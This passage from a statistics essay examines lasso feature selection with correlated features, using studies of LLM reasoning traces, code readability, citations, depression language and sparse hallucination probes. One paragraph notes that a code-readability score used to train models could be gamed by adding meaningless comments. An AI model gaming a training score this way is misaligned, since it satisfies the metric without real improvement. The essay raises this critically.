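In simulations, the decorrelated lasso was still more stable and more accurate than the elastic net with a mixing parameter of 0.2, and it also beat SCAD, MCP and a sparse group lasso that was given the correct groups. On riboflavin data with 71 samples, the stability index rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. The increase is real, but Nouraie and colleagues used 0.75 as the target when choosing λ. On data from 120 rats and 3,083 gene probes, the index rose from about 0.15 to 0.63. *A Stable Lasso* later found decorrelation slightly more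 stable than the Stable Lasso but somewhat less accurate.

### Penalties that keep correlated features apart

Some researchers prefer a list with only one feature from each correlated group, because the others add little information. The independently interpretable lasso adds a penalty for every pair of features, equal to the product of their absolute coefficients times a weight that grows with their correlation. Once one of two strongly correlated features is in the model, the other therefore faces a much higher penalty. The exclusive group lasso needs groups defined in advance. It sums the absolute coefficients within each group, squares each sum, and penalises the total of these squares, multiplied by λ.

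Neither penalty gives a reliable choice between L and S. The extra term for pairs applies only after one of them has entered, and the 14 disputed answers still determine which one enters first. When L enters first, S stays out over a wider range of λ, and the votes remain split over that range. With the exclusive group lasso, the first feature from each group also enters with almost no penalty, even if the whole group is noise, because the slope of a squared total is zero when the total is zero.

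The results in *A Stable Lasso* are consistent with this reasoning. The independently interpretable lasso was about as accurate as the Stable Lasso but much less stable. It was also slow, taking more than 72 hours on seven processor cores to fit 25 simulated data sets, because it needs the correlations between all pairs of features.

### What the repairs cost

| Method | Extra settings | What happens to L and S | Results for logistic regression |
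|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | λ₂ or the mixing parameter | The model usually selects both | Comparison on tumour data |
| Randomised lasso | Weakness, and how often to apply it | Each is selected less often | Simulations, but no theorem |
| Stable Lasso | Ranking method, and how fast the weights approach 1 | The higher-ranked one is selected | None in *A Stable Lasso* |
| Decorrelation | Ranking method | The second becomes a remainder | None from Nouraie and colleagues |

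The elastic net's longer lists weaken the bound on false selections. If each selected feature brings in one near-copy, the number selected from each half of the data doubles, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound quadruples. With 1,000 features and a threshold of 0.9, going from 14 selected features to 28 raises the bound from 0.25 false selections to 1. The analyst can stop the paths earlier to compensate, but then fewer distinct groups are selected.

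The Stable Lasso and decorrelation have a more basic problem with the bound. Its proof requires the selections on two separate halves of the data to be independent, but they aren't, because both methods rank the features using the outcomes of all the observations. Ranking the features separately in each half would restore independence, but L and S could then change places again. A cleaner solution is to rank the features on data that the analyst doesn't use for selection, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step.

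The theory for decorrelation doesn't transfer directly to logistic regression either, because the irrepresentable condition then weights each observation by p(1 − p). Features that are uncorrelated without the weights can be correlated once the weights are applied. In the earlier example of answer length and a cut-off at the average length, applying Gram–Schmidt with length as the first feature lowers the weighted coefficient from 1.25 to about 0.75. This is below the limit of 1, so the L1-penalised model would exclude the cut-off given a large enough sample. In linear regression, the coefficient would be exactly zero.

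## What the selected features explain, and what they do not

The elastic net, cluster frequencies and decorrelation can all make a selected set more stable, but researchers still have to interpret the features it contains. Four recent studies show how they do this.

### Four studies that interpret a selected set

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, asked what distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. They used GPT-5 to give every sentence in 500 reasoning traces one of eight labels, such as Analyze, Explore, Monitor or Verify. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes while solving a problem. Their 74 features are the length of the trace, the share of it spent thinking, the share of text with each label, and the number of times each label follows each other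 label.

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) looks for features of source code that predict how readable people find it. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) examines which web pages ChatGPT, Claude and two Google products cite most often. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026) compares how much users who report an ADHD diagnosis and users who report autism write about nine symptoms of depression.

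| | Li and colleagues | Wang and Barr | Moore and Dunne | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct or not | Readability above the median or not | Logarithm of the citation count | ADHD or autism |
| Observations | 500 traces | 1,100 code samples | 4,015 pages | 582 users |
| Features | 74 | 228 | More than 60 | 9 |
| Model | L1-penalised logistic, `C` = 0.5 | L1-penalised logistic, `C` = 0.08 | Lasso, λ by cross-validation | L1-penalised logistic, `C` by cross-validation |
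| Resampling | None reported | 200 subsamples of 70% | 200 bootstrap samples | 1,000 bootstrap samples per setting |
| Features highlighted | 20 of the 50 selected | Top 11 by rank | 1 selected every time | 2 |
| Accuracy | None reported | Rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings | R² of 0.39 or 0.45 (the paper gives both) | Ranks 60–62% of ADHD–autism pairs correctly |
| Correlation check | None reported | Among the 11 only | Speed measures only | All 36 pairs |

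The penalty in Li and colleagues' model is very weak. With `C` = 0.5 and 500 traces, λ is 1/(0.5 × 500) = 0.004. (Their appendix equates λ with 1/`C` for an average loss, which would make it 2 and remove every feature, because a standardised feature's average product with the residual can't exceed 0.5.) For a noise feature, this average product has a standard deviation of about 0.02 on 500 traces, five times λ, so the model would select most noise features. Li and colleagues say the penalty serves to "select only the most robust signals", but a single fit with this λ doesn't test whether the selected features are robust. Without an accuracy figure, readers also can't tell whether the 50 coefficients predict better than guessing.

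Rizwan and colleagues used a stricter rule, interpreting a symptom only if the model selected it in at least 80% of bootstrap samples, with the same sign, at each of three settings of the filter that picks out relevant tweets. The two symptoms that passed were suicidal thoughts, which autistic users wrote about more, and cognitive problems such as poor concentration, which ADHD users wrote about more.

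The high threshold was necessary because choosing λ for prediction also selects noise features. Anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, hardly differs between the two groups, yet the model selected it in 52–57% of bootstrap samples. The reported frequencies imply that the model selected nearly six of the nine symptoms per sample on average. With a q of six and a threshold of 0.9, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on the expected number of false selections is five, so it gives no protection here. Moore and Dunne also choose λ by cross-validation, and one of their five tests for a real effect is a selection frequency of at least 0.60, which may not be far above what a noise feature reaches.

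Wang and Barr ranked features by selection frequency, repeated the ranking with 15 combinations of language models, and kept the top 11 because adding more features improved predictions only a little. No error bound covers this procedure, because the bounds require pairs of disjoint subsamples and any two 70% subsamples share at least 40% of the data. Wang and Barr also checked that no two of the 11 features have a correlation above 0.9. This check would catch a redundant pair within the list, but not a near-copy of a selected feature that narrowly missed the list.

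### Probes on a network's internal activations

Researchers also use L1-penalised logistic regression to predict a property of the text a neural network is processing from the network's activations, a method called sparse probing. The features are the network's neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) uses a sparse linear classifier to isolate "a precise subset of neurons" that signal hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model.

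Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 348,160 such neurons. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions that it got right every time or never. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression with `C` = 1 and checked the selected neurons in several ways:

| Question set | Neurons selected | Pairs ranked correctly | Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | Agreement between bootstrap fits | Share also ranked at the top with an L2 penalty |
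|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 82% | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 97% | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 63% | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Agreement here is the number of neurons in both selected sets divided by the number in either, so 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six. Cavus and colleagues ran only five bootstrap fits, too few for useful selection frequencies, but the correlations are a problem on their own, because 19 of the 22 selected neurons are highly correlated with a neuron that the penalty left out.

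The probes also work on each other's questions. The NQ-Open probe ranked 81% of BioASQ pairs correctly, although the probes for those two sets have no neurons in common. Cavus and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate detection and localisation separately. The probes detect hallucination without showing that it is located in the neurons they use.

Setting nine of the neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may come from disabling any nine neurons there. The drop to 47.2% is statistically significant compared with the unaltered model, but the test did not compare it with the result for random neurons.

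Other work applies the same penalty to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations with many features, few of them active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses L1 for probes on these features and L2 for its other logistic regressions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a probe with `C` = 1 keeps about 1,400 of 32,768 features, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept ten or fewer with the same `C`. A value of `C` is hard to interpret without knowing the sample size and the scale of the features.

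*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports no difference in performance between the two penalties. If so, a short list of features is as accurate as a longer one, but that accuracy is not evidence that the network itself relies on few features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests probes when the concepts themselves are correlated. For very small probes, choosing neurons by their L1-penalised coefficients works better than choosing those whose average activation differs most between the two classes. Somewhere between five and ten neurons, the second method generally becomes better.

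### Features left out, and coefficients that depend on the rest

A feature that is not selected can still be relevant. If we pair every ADHD user with every autistic user in Rizwan and colleagues' data, the ADHD user has the higher fatigue score more often than the autistic user does, by 17–19 percentage points. The margin for cognitive problems is only slightly larger, at 20–21 points. But fatigue had a selection frequency of 0.76–0.82, so it did not meet the selection rule. Fatigue is correlated with sleep problems (0.37–0.42) and with cognitive problems (0.16–0.26), so some of its information probably reaches the model through them.

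Rizwan and colleagues expected this and also compared the groups on each symptom separately. Someone who saw only the selected features would wrongly conclude that the groups write equally often about fatigue.

A feature's rank also depends on which other features the analyst has collected. Wang and Barr first ranked 181 features, and byte entropy, a measure of how irregular a program's text is, came second. They then added 47 features that measure how hard each part of the code is for a language model to predict. Byte entropy fell to 39th, although neither the code nor the human ratings had changed. Wang and Barr think the new features measure directly what byte entropy measured indirectly. This is plausible, but byte entropy would have fallen in much the same way if the new features were only correlated with it and were sometimes selected in its place.

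In Li and colleagues' model, even a coefficient's sign can depend on which other features are included. The shares of text with each of the eight labels add up to 1, so the intercept can offset adding the same number to all eight coefficients on the unstandardised shares, leaving the predictions unchanged. Among these equivalent sets of coefficients, the L1 penalty selects the one with the smallest total of absolute standardised coefficients, which here leaves Analyze and Implement, the two largest shares, at zero. The coefficient of +0.21 on Verify therefore means that verifying goes with correct answers more than analysing or implementing does.

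If the analyst had left out the share of Explore, which has a coefficient of −0.54, the other seven shares could still reproduce the same predictions exactly, but only with positive coefficients on Analyze and Implement. Those two features, which now look irrelevant, would then look like signs of a good solution.

The transition counts also depend on one another. A trace must leave Explore before it can enter it again, so the number of moves into Explore and the number out of it differ by at most one. The study's largest positive coefficient, +0.41, is for moves from Explore to Monitor. It applies when the share of exploring, the length of the trace and the counts of all other moves are held fixed, and it is hard to imagine a trace that changes only in that way.

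### A feature that only cancels noise

A selected set can also contain suppressors, which help prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature. Researchers were reading the weights of models fitted to brain recordings as maps of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) therefore warned about suppressors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. An L1 penalty doesn't remove the problem, as a second invented data set shows.

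Suppose an automatic grader gives each of 400 answers a score G = Q + B. Q is +1 if the reasoning is sound and −1 if it isn't. B is +1 if the answer has bullet points and −1 if it doesn't. The analyst has G and B but not Q.

| Q | B | G | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 100 | 75 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 100 | 25 |

Bullet points are unrelated to correctness. Exactly half of the answers with them are correct, and half of those without. But among the 200 answers with a G of 0, 75% of those without bullet points are correct and only 25% of those with them. B reveals how much of the grader's score is down to formatting, and G − B equals Q. Standardising G and fitting L1-penalised logistic regression gives these coefficients:

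| λ | G | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | −0.32 |
| 0.02 | 1.21 | −0.76 |
| 0 | 1.55 | −1.10 |

B enters the model when λ falls to 0.073, and its coefficient then grows quickly in size. By a rough calculation, at λ = 0.05 the model would select B on more than nine out of ten random halves of the data, so stability selection would keep it. Someone who read the list of selected features as an account of what makes answers correct would advise against bullet points, but following that advice would not change how many answers are correct.

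Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives each feature's covariance with the model's score. For the unpenalised fit, this covariance is 0.78 for G and 0 for B, which correctly shows that bullet points don't vary with what the model has detected. But any feature correlated with the score also gets a large value, including near-copies such as S and noise features such as T, the thoroughness rating made from L, C and random error. Coefficients and covariances therefore measure different things, and a report can easily give both.

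### Many short models that predict equally well

In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) used the lasso to predict the value of American homes from 150 features. They split the data into ten parts and fitted a separate model to each. The ten models predicted about equally well, but few features had the same role in all of them, and a feature used in one model was often missing from another.

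Different models can be almost equally accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five features out of 30, and he expected many of the resulting models to be almost as accurate as the best. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

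With only the features L (long), S (many steps) and C (contains a check), the set is small enough to list for the original 400 answers. The log-loss is 0.443 with L and C, 0.451 with S and C, and at most 0.443 with all three. The best of the other combinations, L and S, has 0.560. Three models therefore qualify with a margin of 0.01. All three contain C, but one lacks L and another lacks S. So a good model needs C and at least one of L and S, which a single selected set would not show.

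Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure this by reporting the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any model in the set, rather than a single score. The lowest importance of L is zero, because S and C predict well without it, while the lowest importance of C is large. For short logistic models, *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) searches for many nearly optimal sets of features and returns a pool of scoring rules for users to choose from.

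Rudin welcomes a large Rashomon set because, if many models predict well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. This is a strong argument for using a short model to make predictions. But the larger the set, the less reason we have to treat any one model in it as the explanation of the outcome.

### From selection to cause

None of the four studies assigned a feature at random, and their claims differ in how far they go beyond association. Li and colleagues suggest that training or steering models towards the patterns linked with correct answers may improve their reasoning. Problem difficulty could be a simpler explanation for the link, since hard problems probably make a model both explore more and fail more, and none of the 74 features measures difficulty. The researchers could have compared traces within each problem, because the data contain traces by five models on the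 same 100 problems.

Moore and Dunne did make a comparison of this kind. Across all pages, faster pages received fewer citations, apparently because large, well-known brands have slow pages and many citations. Among pages on the same site, the association largely disappeared. Their main finding is that pages receive about 30% more citations for each standard deviation of word overlap with users' prompts. They state that this is not a treatment effect, and that pages with more overlap may be better in unmeasured ways. They nevertheless advise companies to write pages in the language of their customers' questions. The sample contains only pages with at least two citations, so it can't show what gets a page cited in the first place.

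Resampling can't detect whether a relationship changes over time, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same data. Moore and Dunne refitted their regression separately to citations from before April 2026 and from April. The coefficient on word overlap fell from +0.61 to +0.34, and the one on page age went from +0.32 to −0.14, although page age had passed all five of their tests for a real effect. The earlier coefficients explained less than 2% of the variation in April's citations. Even when a feature has a high selection frequency, an analyst needs data from another time or place to know whether the finding will last.

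Features can also measure something other than their names suggest. Rizwan and colleagues point out that difficulty concentrating is a core symptom of ADHD, so their cognitive feature may not reflect depression. The suicidal-ideation result agrees with clinical evidence, but the data can't show whether autistic users have such thoughts more often or are more willing to write about them. Which features are selected also depends on the software that labels the tweets. With an earlier, less precise filter, fatigue, appetite and sleep all met the selection rule, and suicidal ideation met it in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

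### Explaining the model

Many uses of a short model only require explaining its scores, not the world. A lender who turns down an applicant has to explain how the model reached its score, and the coefficients show this completely and exactly. Wang and Barr use their final model, a ridge regression on the 11 features, in this way. For one hard-to-read Java snippet, they break the low score down into −0.264 for operators per line, −0.118 for unusual constants and smaller amounts for other features. Two large language models scored the same snippet 17 and 18 out of 20, though 121 people had given it an average of 2.6 out of 5, and the reasons the language models wrote can't be added up to produce their scores.

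An arbitrary choice between near-copies often doesn't matter for explaining the model's scores. If the model uses L, then citing L correctly explains its score, even though S would have done as well. On the 386 answers where L and S agree, a model with L and C and a model with S and C give probabilities within half a percentage point of each other.

The choice does matter for the other 14 answers. For example, the first model gives a long answer with few steps and a check a 95% chance of being correct, while the second gives it 45.5%. Both models are accurate overall and their calculations are fully visible, but the result for this answer depends on which near-copy the penalty happened to keep. If the 14 were loan applicants, they could fairly complain that their results depended on that choice.

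The choice also matters once people respond to the model. Padding an answer raises its score under the first model, while splitting the same text into more steps raises it under the second. Wang and Barr's features have a similar weakness. They define operator density as operators per non-empty line, which includes comment lines. Deleting comments therefore raises the density and lowers the readability score. The score should fall, but not because of operator density. Adding meaningless comments lowers the density and so raises the score. Wang and Barr suggest using the score to guide the training of code-writing models, and a model trained that way could learn to add such comments.

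### What a careful report should show

This table covers the 400 answers, using the idealised halves with λ = 0.19 and a threshold of 0.8. The log-losses come from models refitted without a penalty.

| Cluster | Correlation within it | Selection frequency of each feature | Frequency of the cluster | Log-loss after swapping or dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: L, S | 0.93 | L 70%, S 30% | 100% | 0.443 with L and C, 0.451 with S and C, 0.611 with C alone |
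| Check: C | – | 100% | 100% | 0.562 with L alone |

The last column is the least common in practice and probably the most useful. It shows that L and S are nearly interchangeable and that dropping either cluster makes predictions substantially worse. The analyst should measure these losses on data not used for selection, because a feature selected on a sample has a small advantage in that sample.

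With more features, the analyst can print the correlation matrix for the selected features and their closest competitors. Cavus and colleagues suggest finding each selected feature's highest correlation with any feature left out and, as a rule of thumb, treating the list with suspicion if more than about 30% of these correlations exceed 0.7. The check works even with 348,160 features, but it compares features two at a time, so it can't find a feature that is a combination of several others, such as Li and colleagues' shares of text. Regressing each selected feature on all the rest would find such combinations, provided there are many more observations than features.

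A report of selection frequencies should also give the threshold and state whether the analyst chose it before seeing the results, as Rizwan and colleagues did. It should include the frequency that a noise feature reaches under the same settings. In their study, anhedonia happened to provide this baseline, at 52–57%. An analyst can get one deliberately by adding a few shuffled copies of real features.

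Analysts should report λ on the scale of the average log-loss, or else `C` and the number of observations in each fit. They should also report the subsample size, the software, and whether they standardised the features. The software matters partly because Liblinear, the solver in four of the studies above, penalises the intercept along with the coefficients. If several observations come from the same problem, patient or website, analysts should report whether they resampled whole groups.

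The table shows that length or number of steps, together with the presence of a check, predicts correctness in the 400 answers, but showing that length and checking make answers correct would require an experiment.
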